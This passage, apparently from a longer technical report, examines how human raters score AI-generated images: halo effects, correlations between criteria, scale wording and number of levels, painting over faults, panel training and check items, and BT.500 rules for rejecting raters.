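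*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a halo effect in data on human preferences for AI images, where people ranked images with more attractive faces higher. But these were overall preferences, and someone may reasonably prefer an image because the face in it is attractive. Better evidence of a halo effect would be if images with more attractive faces got higher marks for something unrelated to attractiveness, such as showing the right number of cats.

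The bias was comparatively low for ImageReward. Its raters described and rated each image before ranking, which the researchers suggest may have made them concentrate on image quality and take more time. If they are right, separate ratings may help even when the final product is a ranking.

Scores on two criteria can be linked without any rater error. A distorted face makes most portraits less attractive, and Dong and colleagues accept that structural problems such as objects of the wrong size affect how good an image looks. It is difficult to keep these real effects in the scores while excluding those that come only from the rater's mood.

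Their rule is that an expert who marks one criterion should ignore the others, unless a fault is severe enough to change the judgment. A cat with five legs is still a cat, so the extra leg shouldn't affect the mark for prompt following. If the model has produced a tangle of legs and fur that nobody would recognise as a cat, the image fails to show what the user asked for, and the expert should lower the marks for both prompt following and structural accuracy. For structural accuracy and aesthetic quality, the exception applies when a severe problem with another criterion directly affects the judgment. This wording is looser and relies heavily on the experts' training, particularly when they have to decide how much a malformed hand reduces aesthetic quality.

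Other researchers try to direct raters' attention before they score an image. For RichHF-18K, annotators read the prompt and then clicked on every spot where the image was implausible or didn't match the prompt. Each click represented a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. They gave the scores only after this, when they had already found flaws such as a sixth finger. The instructions in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) are simpler. Annotators first rate whether the image fully represents the caption, then look for irregular shapes and textures and rate the image's quality.

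### What the experts' correlations can prove

Dong and colleagues tested their rule by correlating each expert's marks on one criterion with the same expert's marks on another. For the four experts they report, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.17 between prompt following and structural accuracy, 0.09 to 0.15 between prompt following and aesthetic quality, and 0.26 to 0.28 between structural accuracy and aesthetic quality. All are below 0.3, and the researchers conclude that the criteria are nearly independent. They attribute the higher correlation between structure and aesthetics to severe structural failures that also spoil the look of an image.

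The results rule out the most extreme halo effect, in which experts form one opinion of an image and give it the same mark on all three criteria, because that would produce correlations close to 1. But low correlations can also come from noisy marks. If an expert who gives an image a 3 today might give it a 4 tomorrow, part of each mark is random, and the random parts are unrelated across criteria, which lowers the correlations.

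The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that an expert's marks on two criteria, $x$ and $y$, each consist of a true score and a random error:

$$x = t_x + e_x, \qquad y = t_y + e_y$$

The reliability of the marks, $\rho_x$ or $\rho_y$, is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. Random errors make the marks more spread out without making them move together. They therefore shrink the correlation:

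$$r_{xy} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}, \qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. If the marks for structure and aesthetics each had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.27 would imply a true one of $0.27/0.8$, or about 0.34. With a reliability of 0.6 it would imply 0.45. With 0.4 it would imply about 0.68, and few people would call two qualities with that correlation nearly independent.

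Dong and colleagues don't report the reliability of the marks, so we can't tell which of these figures is closest. A value of 0.4 is plausible, since Krippendorff's alpha, a rough guide to the reliability of one person's marks, was 0.39 in Eldesokey and colleagues' study. ByteDance's trained experts may well be more reliable. An expert may also agree more with their own earlier marks than with their colleagues' marks, and this self-consistency matters more for studying how that expert's own opinions relate to one another.

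The correction has a weakness of its own, because it assumes that the errors on the two criteria are unrelated. A halo effect breaks this assumption. If the expert is in a generous mood about an image, both marks go up together, and the covariance of the marks has two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{cov}(t_x,t_y) + \mathrm{cov}(e_x,e_y)$$

A halo effect, where a rater's impression of one quality influences the scores for others, can also contribute to the correlation between criteria. An observed correlation of 0.27 could come from closely linked qualities that experts rate with random error, or from unrelated qualities and a moderate halo effect. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence that the rule worked. Correlations from before the experts were trained, or from a panel without the rule, would help as a comparison.

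### Why the models' averages give different correlations

The average scores of the six models in ByteDance's test show a very different pattern. The right-hand column of this table is calculated from the published averages.

| Pair of criteria | Individual experts' marks | Averages of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt following and structural accuracy | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Prompt following and aesthetic quality | 0.09 to 0.15 | −0.13 |
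| Structural accuracy and aesthetic quality | 0.26 to 0.28 | −0.22 |

Scores for prompt following and structural accuracy are almost unrelated from image to image, but models that do well on one also do well on the other. Structural accuracy and aesthetic quality are the most strongly correlated pair in the individual scores, but their averages are slightly negatively correlated.

Both can be true. Suppose one model averages half a point higher than another on both prompt following and body structure. Two images from the same model may still differ by two points on either criterion, because one lacks a pillow the prompt asked for or has a badly drawn hand. These differences are much larger than the half-point gap and make it hard to see in single images. Averaging over 1,508 images largely cancels them, along with the experts' random errors, and leaves the gap visible.

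The covariance of the marks splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{cov}_{\text{all marks}} = \mathrm{cov}_{\text{within models}} + \mathrm{cov}_{\text{between models}}$$

For prompt following and structural accuracy, the six averages give a covariance between models of about 0.12. If the individual marks on each criterion have a standard deviation of about one point, which is plausible on a scale of 1 to 5, this adds about 0.12 to the correlation. The experts' correlations were only 0.12 to 0.17, so differences between good and bad models may explain most of it, and the two kinds of fault may be close to unrelated within a single model's images.

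For structure and aesthetics, the covariance between models is about −0.01, too small to matter. The correlation of 0.27 must therefore come from images by the same model: those with worse structure also get lower marks for their looks. This fits Dong and colleagues' explanation that bad structure spoils an image, but a halo effect would look the same. (Both calculations assume that the four experts marked similar numbers of images from all six models.)

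Structural accuracy adds almost nothing to the ranking of these six models. Developers still need it to see which images went wrong and how, because an image that follows its prompt perfectly may well have a malformed hand.

Six models are very few for a correlation, though. The usual approximation gives the −0.13 a 95% confidence interval of about −0.85 to 0.76, which is compatible with almost any relationship. Without Midjourney V6.1, whose images look good but follow prompts badly, the correlation is 0.37. The 0.99 is less uncertain, with an interval that starts at about 0.90, but ByteDance chose the six models as representative rather than at random. A model that draws anatomy very well but understands language poorly could weaken the pattern considerably.

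In Alibaba's human scores, alignment and aesthetics have a correlation of about 0.998 across the 18 models that Li, Hu and colleagues tested, compared with −0.13 across ByteDance's six models. The 18 models are newer and differ much more in ability, which alone would raise the correlation. The overlap in the definitions and a halo effect may also contribute. Averaging over many images removes random errors but not a halo effect, because a model whose images usually look lovely would get slightly higher scores on every criterion nearly every time.

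Two experts score each image, so ByteDance could use its existing marks to correlate one expert's marks for structure with the other's marks for aesthetics. This would prevent one expert's passing mood from affecting both sets of marks. If the correlation fell well below the original 0.27, much of the original correlation would probably be due to a halo effect within individual experts' marks. If it stayed about the same, the cause would have to be in the images or in a bias that both experts share. To detect a shared bias, the company could retouch some portraits to remove the sixth finger, change nothing else, and give the two versions to different experts. The marks for structure should rise, and any rise in the marks for prompt following would be a halo effect.

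## Writing the five levels, and when other forms of rating work better

Raters may agree that a sixth finger counts against structural accuracy but disagree about how much it should lower the score. One might give the portrait a 4 because everything else is right, and another a 2 because nobody could use the picture. Written descriptions of the levels can settle many of these cases in advance. For some faults, though, raters agree more when they do something other than choose a number.

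### Labels and descriptions

The simplest scale has only a word or two for each mark. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked raters to score how consistent an image was with its prompt on such a scale, where 5 meant consistent, 4 mostly consistent, 3 somewhat consistent, 2 mostly inconsistent and 1 inconsistent. For the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat", three raters gave the same image a 2, a 3 and a 4. All of them had noticed that it didn't quite match, but they couldn't tell from "mostly" and "somewhat" how much that mattered. Another rater gave a 4 to a good image of a giraffe in a field, possibly because it was in black and white, although the prompt didn't mention colour.

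*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* reports a direct test of the wording, in which crowd workers rated 200 images, half real photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. With typical short labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 for alignment and 0.18 for fidelity, which is barely better than chance. With more specific questions and labels, it rose to 0.26 and 0.39. Some of the gain in fidelity probably came from the new question, because the researchers first asked about general quality and then asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated.

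Specific descriptions of the levels don't help much when raters can't work out what the prompt means. The researchers later used them with better-qualified workers, and alpha reached 0.48 for alignment and 0.41 for fidelity on images made from ordinary photo captions. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with rare words and misspellings, it fell to 0.19 and 0.13.

### What separates a 3 from a 4

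In *MEF*, Dong and colleagues explain each level in a chart with example images. The descriptions below, which are not ByteDance's, illustrate how someone might write the levels for structural accuracy.

| Mark | Illustrative description for structural accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | Everything in the image is complete and well formed, even on close inspection. |
| 4 | There are one or two small faults that most viewers would miss unless they looked for them, such as a crooked handle on a cup in the background. |
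| 3 | There is a fault that most viewers would notice, but the main subject is basically sound, as with a sixth finger. Alternatively, there are many small faults. |
| 2 | The main subject has a serious fault, such as a fifth leg on a cat. Alternatively, there are several faults of the kind that would each earn a 3. |
| 1 | The main subject has collapsed into a shape that makes no physical sense, or it has several serious faults. |

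An image scores 3 rather than 4 if people would notice the fault without searching for it, and 2 rather than 3 if the basic form of the main subject is wrong. Two raters can still disagree about what most viewers would notice, but they are answering the same question. The levels assigned to the examples roughly follow Dong and colleagues, who mention limb errors as faults that earn a 1 or 2 and treat errors in hands or small background objects as minor.

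These descriptions start from the worst fault and then allow for the number of faults. If the worst fault alone would earn the mark $w$, the image gets

$$m = \max(1,\; w - d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if there are several faults of that severity and 0 otherwise. Simply adding up deductions would work badly. Suppose that a small fault costs half a point and a serious one costs two. A street scene with eight barely visible faults in the crowd would get a 1, while a cat with five legs would get a 3. Counting also penalises models for prompts that ask for many people, since forty people have eighty hands to get wrong.

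Descriptions can also tie the marks to what the image is for. *FACTIFY3M* (2023), a dataset for checking claims in text and pictures, had ten raters mark generated images from 1 to 5. An image with noticeable errors gets a 4 if they don't affect a reader's ability to judge whether the claim is true, and a 2 if they do. The boundary is clear, but the marks are of little use for any other purpose. A portrait with a melted background might get a 4 if the claim concerns only the person.

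It also helps to tell raters what to ignore. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get facts right and collects separate human ratings of image quality. A factual error doesn't lower the quality mark unless the rater can also see a defect such as blur, distortion or objects passing through each other. A sharp diagram that wrongly shows a convex lens spreading parallel rays apart, instead of bringing them together, would therefore keep a high quality mark.

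### One level for everything

Some published scales describe several criteria in each level. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to test a method for steering an image model while it generates. A 5 is an outstanding image that matches its prompt in all key respects. A 3 has noticeable visual flaws, with some important elements missing or wrong, and a 1 has severe artefacts and fails to reflect the prompt.

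Every level therefore describes an image whose appearance and prompt following are about equally good. When they aren't, annotators should give a 2 or 3, depending on how serious the problem is. If the prompt asks for an orca, a flawless tiger and a badly deformed orca would both fall in this range. On the scale for structural accuracy, the tiger would get a 5 and the orca a 1 or 2.

Two annotators reached an alpha of 0.768 despite the mixed criteria, though they were rating images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model whose mistakes are often glaring. Zhang and colleagues found that their method raised the average score from 3.00 to 3.60 on 50 prompts. This is good evidence that the annotators liked the images better overall, but a mixed score doesn't separate looks from prompt following.

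*WeGenBench* (2026) mixes even more qualities in its six-level scale, written for an AI judge. The top level requires excellent aesthetics, perfect texture and no technical flaws. An obvious text error, an extreme deformity or extremely poor aesthetics is enough to put an image in the bottom level. Taken literally, the scale places a handsome poster with one clearly misspelt word one level below an unattractive picture of a deformed person. That could make sense for a company deciding which images to publish, because the poster is unusable until someone corrects it.

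### Why five levels

Using five levels is partly a habit inherited from telephone and television tests, and some studies use other numbers. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) grades each aspect of an image A, B or C, for meeting the requirements highly, moderately or not at all. *ImageReward* uses seven levels, and the human reviewers in Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Bench used ten. None of these studies compares different numbers of levels on the same images.

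A rough calculation shows what extra levels can add. Suppose that the true quality of the images is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and that the scale has $k$ evenly spaced levels. A rater has to round each opinion to the nearest level, and opinions about the same image vary between raters with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The typical error of one mark is then about

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{16}{12\,(k-1)^2}}$$

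The second term comes from the rounding. A plausible value for $\sigma$ is 0.8, which would often put the highest and lowest of six raters two points apart.

| Number of levels | Typical error of one mark, in points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.80 |

Going from two levels to five removes about 40% of the error, but going from five to a hundred removes only another 6%, because most of the remaining error is disagreement between raters. Each level also needs a written description, and the difference between a 71 and a 72 would be hard to describe. Seven levels would be defensible if the descriptions were clear. The number of levels matters most for the scores of single images, since rounding errors largely cancel in an average over many images of varied quality.

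Two levels are enough when an image can only meet a requirement or fail it, as with "a living room without a coffee table". They work less well for requirements that an image can partly meet. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) scores each requirement separately from 0 to 5, and its instructions state that this is not a binary check of correctness. An image can earn partial credit for keeping some of the features the user wanted.

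### Painting over faults and checking words

In a May 2026 study, Eldesokey and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) tested whether the form of rating should depend on what people are rating. The same six annotators, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, used every method, so the differences between methods don't come from differences between people. For each skill, they rated images that three models (FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo) had made from 30 prompts. The researchers had started with 20 prompts but added more because the measures of agreement weren't yet stable.

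| What annotators judged | How they answered | Alpha (95% interval) | Wide disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artefacts | Mark from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) | 62.2% |
| Visual artefacts | Painting over faulty regions | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) | 0% |
| Text in the image | Yes or no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | 28.75% |
| Text in the image | Mark from 1 to 5 | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 18.75% |
| Text in the image | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) | 3.9% |
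| Styles, landmarks and named things | Yes or no | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | Not given |
| Styles, landmarks and named things | Yes or no, with reference images | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) | Not given |
| Styles, landmarks and named things | Mark from 0 to 5, with reference images | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) | Not given |

The last column gives the share of images whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least 40% of the scale, which is two points on a scale of 1 to 5.

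For artefacts, annotators painted over every region that looked wrong, and the researchers calculated the fraction of the image's pixels that were painted. The fall in wide disagreement from 62.2% to zero was almost inevitable, because two annotators would have to differ by 40% of the image's area to count as disagreeing widely, and few faults are that large. The rise in alpha is better evidence that agreement improved, since the two intervals don't overlap. The annotators painted the same clear defects but differed on how far a fault extended and on whether to include reflections and compression artefacts.

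The 1-to-5 scale may also have been a weak comparison. It combined realism and freedom from artefacts in a single score, and the paper lists no descriptions for its levels. A scale for structural accuracy alone, with a written description of each level, might well have done better than 0.39. The study shows that painting produces more agreement than a loosely defined score, which is useful because such scores are common.

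Text gave a different result, because marks did better than yes-or-no answers. Annotators who can only say whether the text is correct have to treat one wrong letter like complete gibberish, or else overlook it. With word-by-word marking, they judge each requested word and also mark the gaps where extra text appears. The score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{extra}})}{N_{\text{words}}}$$

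where $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of correct words, $N_{\text{extra}}$ the number of gaps with unwanted text and $N_{\text{words}}$ the number of requested words. Suppose that a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the model writes "OPEN OPEN 24 HUORS". Two of the three words are right and one gap contains an extra word, so the score is 1/3. A developer can also see that the model repeated one word and misspelt another.

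When the researchers treated each word and gap as a separate item, alpha rose to 0.96. The intervals for yes-or-no answers and word-by-word marking don't overlap, but the interval for 1-to-5 marks overlaps both, so it is less certain that 1-to-5 marks rank between them. The figures for wide disagreement also make yes-or-no answers look worse than they are, because a single dissenting annotator puts two answers at opposite ends of the scale.

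With styles, landmarks and named things, the main problem was that annotators didn't know what the image should show. Someone who has never heard of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru can't say whether the bottle in an image is right. Annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time without reference images, and 2.5% of the time when they saw three automatically retrieved images of the real thing.

Annotators found yes or no too rigid for judging a resemblance, so the researchers also tried marks from 0 (completely wrong) to 5 (a perfect match). Alpha was highest with these marks, but all three intervals overlap. The fall in "unsure" answers is much stronger evidence that the references helped. The references helped less with artistic styles, because annotators without an art background might not know which features to compare, such as brush strokes or the intensity of colours.

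The study's main weakness is its panel. All six annotators were specialists in computer vision, who know what typical faults look like and may paint more carefully than crowd workers on piece rates would. Agreement on painting stabilised after about four annotators, while agreement on 1-to-5 marks for artefacts still depended on which annotators were included. But every subset of annotators was drawn from the same six people, so the analysis can't show how a different kind of panel would behave.

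### A ruined hand covers very little of the picture

Agreement about the painted area is useful only if the area measures what people care about. Eldesokey and colleagues then compared four models, including Google's Nano-Banana and Alibaba's Wan-2.5-preview, on 43 prompts. The models scored 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995 on artefacts, where 1 means that nobody painted anything. The researchers suggest that recent models have largely closed the gap in suppressing artefacts.

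The scores are weak evidence that the problem is nearly solved. A score of 0.995 means that annotators painted 0.5% of the average image. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that is a square about 72 pixels wide, roughly enough to cover a hand in a full-length portrait. A model that ruined one hand in every such portrait could therefore score 0.995. The AI judge in Qwen-Image-Bench found clear anatomical defects in most images from even the best model, which also counts against that conclusion.

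Scoring by area also gives the wrong weight to different faults. A slightly odd texture across a wall could lower the score ten times as much as a face with three eyes, and the same ruined hand lowers it more in a close-up than in a wide shot. Some of this is reasonable, since people notice large faults more easily, but severity doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Missing parts are also hard to mark, since a cat with three legs has no faulty leg to paint over. The researchers list missing objects and parts among the failures their method doesn't fully capture.

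The painted regions are still useful because they show a developer where the faults are. A panel could get a better score from them by counting the images with a fault on the main subject, or by asking annotators to grade the severity of each region. Either score would have a different alpha from the area, so the panel would have to test agreement again.

### Four ways to rate prompt following

Wiles and colleagues, at Google, ran a much larger comparison, but only for prompt following. Forty raters spent 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers on images that four models had made from 2,000 prompts. The raters used four methods:

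- They gave the image a mark from 1 to 5.
- They marked each word of the prompt as matching the image or not.
- They answered yes-or-no questions that a program had written from the prompt.
- They chose the better match from two images.

Here "word by word" refers to the words of the prompt, whereas the KAUST annotators checked words in the image. The table gives the range of alpha across the four models or, for choices between two images, across pairs of models. Half of the prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers created the other half to test particular skills.

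| Method | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, skill prompts | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 | 2–20% |
| Word by word | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 | 13–44% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 | 30–37% |
| Choice between two | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 | Not given |

Raters usually agreed more when they judged words or answered questions than when they gave one mark, though they also answered "unsure" more often. Judging words took about 30 seconds longer per image. ByteDance's procedure has two experts each rate 1,508 images per model, so an extra 30 seconds per image would add about 25 hours of work for each model.

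The extra agreement didn't make the scores better at predicting which of two images raters would choose. On the prompts with the most consistent ratings, scores from single 1-to-5 marks predicted 71.3% of the choices, compared with 70.9% for word-by-word scores and 71.8% for yes-or-no questions. The finer methods were more useful for diagnosis, showing more clearly than the single marks that counting and complex language were particularly hard for the models.

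The rating method also affected which model scored lowest on average. On the existing prompts, it was Imagen with 1-to-5 marks and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with yes-or-no questions. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts that raters judged consistently, such conflicts between methods became rarer, and on the skill prompts they disappeared. But this filtering probably favours easy prompts. Among the existing prompts, those with high agreement averaged 54 characters and those with high disagreement averaged 173.

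Each of the finer methods has characteristic errors. When a prompt called for more shirts than pizzas, raters agreed that the image had the quantities wrong but marked different words as the mismatch. For "A church without a steeple", the program generated a question about whether the church had a steeple, so a correct image would lose a point. For "A wood carving of an owl", its questions covered whether there was an owl and whether there was a wood carving, but not whether the owl was the carving. A person giving a single score wouldn't make these mistakes, because they would compare the image with the whole prompt.

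### Which criteria suit a single number

Of the three criteria, aesthetic quality is the best suited to a single mark. Composition and colour harmony are properties of the whole image, so annotators usually can't point to a problem by ticking a word in the prompt or painting a region. Eldesokey and colleagues keep the 1-to-5 mark for aesthetics in their final procedure, but they didn't test an alternative and don't report how well annotators agreed. The levels are also harder to describe for aesthetics, because there are fewer definite faults to mention.

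Prompt following consists of separate requirements, so it is a good candidate for yes-or-no questions if each question is narrow enough. For *KnowVis*, five annotators answered 288 such questions about 50 images. They all agreed on 82.6% of the questions, and alpha was 0.766. In the KAUST study, one yes-or-no answer had to cover all the requested text, and alpha was lower, at 0.63.

Yu and colleagues combine the yes-or-no answers in two ways. For prompts that test one specific piece of knowledge, they multiply the answers, so an image that meets four out of five requirements scores 0. For open-ended prompts they take the average, and the same image scores 0.8. Both methods give every requirement equal weight, whereas a person giving a 1-to-5 mark can take into account that the cats may matter more than the pillows. ByteDance collects both marks and yes-or-no checks, which seems sensible if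 a company can afford it.

Of the three qualities, structural accuracy is the least suited to a score alone, because a 2 doesn't show whether the problem is a hand, a chair or a shadow. Raters can show where the problem is by painting over it, but they still need to give a score, since only a person's judgment of severity can rate an image with a ruined face below one with an odd patch of wall. A score can also account for something absent, such as a cat's missing leg, which raters can't paint over.

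## Selecting, training and checking the panel

Written descriptions of each score only help if raters apply them in the same way. Two experts may agree that a serious fault in the main subject earns a 2, but disagree about whether a cat's fifth leg is serious. ByteDance therefore trains its raters, tests them before they start and checks their work afterwards. These steps should make the scores more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

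### From recruitment to recertification

According to *MEF*, ByteDance's panel usually has fewer than 20 experts, who give the 1-to-5 marks and also make the expert choices in the pairwise ranking. Some are designers, but the paper doesn't state what qualifies someone as an expert or how closely the panel works with the team behind Seedream. For television tests, ITU recommends in BT.500 that nobody directly involved in developing a system should help to judge it.

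The recruits then learn the criteria and levels from guidelines with example images. A trainer might show them a portrait with a sixth finger, ask each for a mark, and then explain why the guidelines give it a 3. Other examples show faults that could affect several criteria. Two pieces of BT.500's advice for this stage apply equally well to generated images. The training pictures should be about as hard to judge as those in the test but not the same ones, because viewers may remember the answers. The trainer also shouldn't imply that the worst picture they see has to get the lowest mark. Otherwise, raters who see only good images might give a 1 to an image with a slightly crooked cup.

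The experts have to pass a test before starting work. The published threshold of at least 85% agreement with the existing experts and a kappa above 0.8 applies to simulated pairwise comparisons. Dong and colleagues mention "qualification and consistency tests" for all raters but give no threshold for the 1-to-5 marks.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

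$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In ByteDance's pairwise comparisons, an expert can choose the left image, the right image, "both good" or "both bad". If all four answers are equally common, two people agree by chance 25% of the time, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If experts choose each side 40% of the time and each "both" answer 10% of the time, chance agreement rises to 34%, and a candidate needs about 87% agreement to reach the same kappa. The kappa requirement is therefore usually stricter than the agreement requirement.

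The same 85% threshold would be unrealistic for marks. Suppose raters' opinions of an image have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the value used earlier to compare scales of different lengths. Two raters would then give the same mark only about a third of the time, and marks no more than a point apart about 80% of the time. A test for marks needs its own threshold, such as a maximum average distance from the panel's marks.

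Two qualified experts independently rate the images for each prompt, viewing the images from all the models side by side. ByteDance's software adds check items with known right answers, which make up 5% of the work, and quality-control specialists recheck 25% of the work by hand. ByteDance temporarily suspends experts who fall below its standards and requires all experts to requalify periodically, though the paper doesn't give the interval.

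With six models, the experts have 9,048 images to mark, which means 18,096 ratings when two people mark each image. If 20 experts shared the work equally, each would mark about 905 images, see about 45 check items and have about 226 images rechecked. That should be enough to expose someone who is often careless. The paper doesn't specify whether a specialist's mark replaces the expert's when they disagree, or whether specialists can see the original marks, which could influence their own.

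### What check items can detect

ByteDance's check items for pairwise comparisons are pairs in which one image is clearly better. The company selects them over several rounds of evaluation, keeping those on which people nearly always agree. It also flags members of the public who answer more than three standard deviations faster than average or who choose the same option dozens of times in a row. Dong and colleagues report that these measures together narrowed the confidence intervals of the Elo scores by 30%.

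Check items work better for people who do a lot of rating. The published results contain more than 3,100 comparisons per expert, with over 150 check pairs. The public comparisons came from a user base of over a thousand, so the average user made at most about a hundred and saw about five check pairs. A user who looks properly at only half the pairs and picks a side at random for the rest would get each check pair right 75% of the time, and all five right 24% of the time.

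Easy check items also miss most of the disagreements that matter in a trained panel. An expert who gives every image with a sixth finger a 2, when the guidelines require a 3, will still recognise that a ruined image is worse than a good one. Harder check items could reveal this error, but someone at ByteDance would first have to decide the correct score. These items would then usefully measure whether experts follow the company's decision, rather than whether they are paying attention.

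*ImagenHub* (2023) describes a similar procedure for paid online workers. The researchers required each worker to rate a whole set of 150 to 200 images in one go, so that they could compare workers on the same images. Workers scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for matching its instructions and for visual quality. For each task, the researchers had rated 10 to 20 images with obvious answers themselves, and they rejected workers who did badly on these. Obvious answers are easier to find with three widely spaced levels than on a scale of 1 to 5, where a reasonable person can often defend either of two neighbouring marks.

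### How well do the experts agree?

Dong and colleagues don't report any measure of how well the experts' 1-to-5 marks agreed for any of the three criteria. The low correlations between criteria don't show agreement either, because two experts could each judge the criteria separately and still disagree about nearly every image.

This is a serious gap because most of the framework's quality controls are meant to produce agreement, and readers can't check whether they did. ByteDance could fill it without new ratings, since two experts have already marked every image. It would probably find different levels of agreement for the three criteria, which a single figure for the whole panel would hide. Whether a pillow is missing is a matter of fact, but experts could all follow the guidelines and still disagree about whether a colour scheme is harmonious.

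Experts' agreement on scores has to be measured separately from their agreement on pairwise choices. An expert who consistently scores images a point lower than a colleague may still choose the same winner in every pair. Two experts who would both give both images in a pair a 4 might choose different winners.

### Marks given side by side

An absolute rating is supposed to depend only on the image and the level descriptions, but ByteDance's experts see up to 24 images for each prompt, four from each of six models, so they inevitably compare the images with each other. Dong and colleagues chose this arrangement to reduce the biases that can arise when people rate images in isolation.

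The main benefit of having the same expert mark every model's images for a prompt is that differences between raters largely cancel out. If an expert who is half a point harsher than average marks images from models A and B, both marks are half a point too low, but the difference between them is unaffected. If one expert marked all of model A's images and another marked all of model B's, a difference in harshness between the experts would look like a difference between the models. Showing the images side by side also helps an expert mark consistently within a prompt, because the images already marked are still on the screen.

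SAMVIQ, a television test method in BT.500, similarly lets a viewer play several versions of the same scene, one at a time and in any order, and change the marks before moving on. The software changes which button plays which version from scene to scene, so that viewers can't vote out of habit. SAMVIQ also shows why raters shouldn't know where an image comes from. It includes the original recording twice, once labelled "reference" and once unlabelled. ITU reports that the label influences about 30% of viewers, who give the labelled copy the highest possible score and the unlabelled copy a very different one. ByteDance hides the models' names in pairwise comparisons, but its paper doesn't explicitly mention hiding them when raters give marks.

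The drawback is that a score can depend on the other images shown, as BT.500 warns for television. Four laboratories in different countries tested this by showing the same pictures among mostly good ones and among mostly bad ones. They found the effect with two of the three methods they tried, including one based on direct comparison. A generated image with a slightly odd hand could likewise get a 4 alongside images from weak models and a 3 alongside images from strong ones.

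Seedream 3.0's score of 3.87 for structural accuracy might therefore fall if ByteDance showed the same images beside those of today's best models. Describing what each score means should limit this effect, because an expert who knows to give a 3 to an image with a sixth finger has less reason to compare it with the others. ByteDance could measure the remaining effect by showing some of the Seedream images without competitors to one group of experts and beside stronger models' images to another.

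### Fifteen viewers or two experts

The ITU recommends at least 15 viewers for a television test. A study of limited scope, such as an exploratory one, can use fewer, but the researchers should label it informal. The viewers can be experts or non-experts, depending on the study's purpose. Either way, the organisers normally check their eyesight and colour vision, and report details such as age, gender and occupation.

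BT.500 also has a quicker procedure that needs only nine experts and can take place in a quiet office. ITU allows it when there isn't enough time or money for a formal test, but doesn't accept the results as a replacement. The results can give an early indication of quality and a preliminary ranking. With 15 or more experts, the organisers can carry out a fuller statistical analysis.

By these standards, two experts per image are very few. If marks for the same image have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of two has a standard error of 0.57 points, compared with 0.21 for the average of 15. ByteDance can't say with confidence whether a single portrait should get a 3 or a 4. But its main aim is to score models, and each model's average on a criterion is based on 3,016 marks, which removes most of the random error, so it makes sense to spend the budget on more images instead of more marks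 per image.

More images don't make up for having few people. If most of the experts dislike a certain glossy style, they will dislike it in all 1,508 images from a model that favours it, and averaging won't remove the effect. ITU notes a related problem in television research, where different laboratories have got systematically different results, possibly because their viewers had different levels of skill.

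### Removing a rater

Even a well-trained panel may include someone whose marks are very different from everyone else's. The traditional solution is to discard that person's marks. BT.500 sets out a rule for this, which *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) writes out as an algorithm:

1. For each picture, calculate the average mark and the standard deviation.
2. Count how often each viewer's mark is unusually high or unusually low. A mark is unusual if it is at least two standard deviations from the average, or $\sqrt{20}$ (about 4.5) if the marks for that picture don't follow a roughly normal distribution.
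3. Reject a viewer if at least 5% of their marks are unusual and these are fairly evenly divided between high and low, so that the difference between the two counts is less than 30% of their sum.

The last condition keeps the rule from excluding people who are merely strict. Someone with ten unusually low marks and no unusually high ones is probably applying a harsher standard, while someone with five of each may be answering at random. The ITU limits the rule to small panels (fewer than 20 viewers, for example) made up entirely of non-experts, and researchers should apply it only once to the same results.

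This rule is no use to ByteDance, partly because its raters are experts and partly because the rule needs considerably more people to rate each image. In a group of $N$ marks, no mark can be more than $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations from the average. That limit is 0.71 for two marks and 1.79 for five. Both are below the rule's threshold of two standard deviations, so it could never reject anyone, however strange their marks were.

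The rule can also miss obvious problems in larger panels. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of Netflix ratings in which a software fault had shuffled four viewers' marks among the videos. All four had enough unusual marks to meet the rule's threshold, but it rejected only three, because too many of the fourth viewer's unusual marks were on one side. Rejection also wastes data, since it discards a whole session's marks from a viewer who lost concentration for ten minutes.

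### Correcting for bias and inconsistency

The alternative is to keep everyone's marks and estimate how each person rates. Li, Bampis and colleagues assume that every mark has three parts:

$$u_{ij} = \psi_j + \Delta_i + v_i X$$

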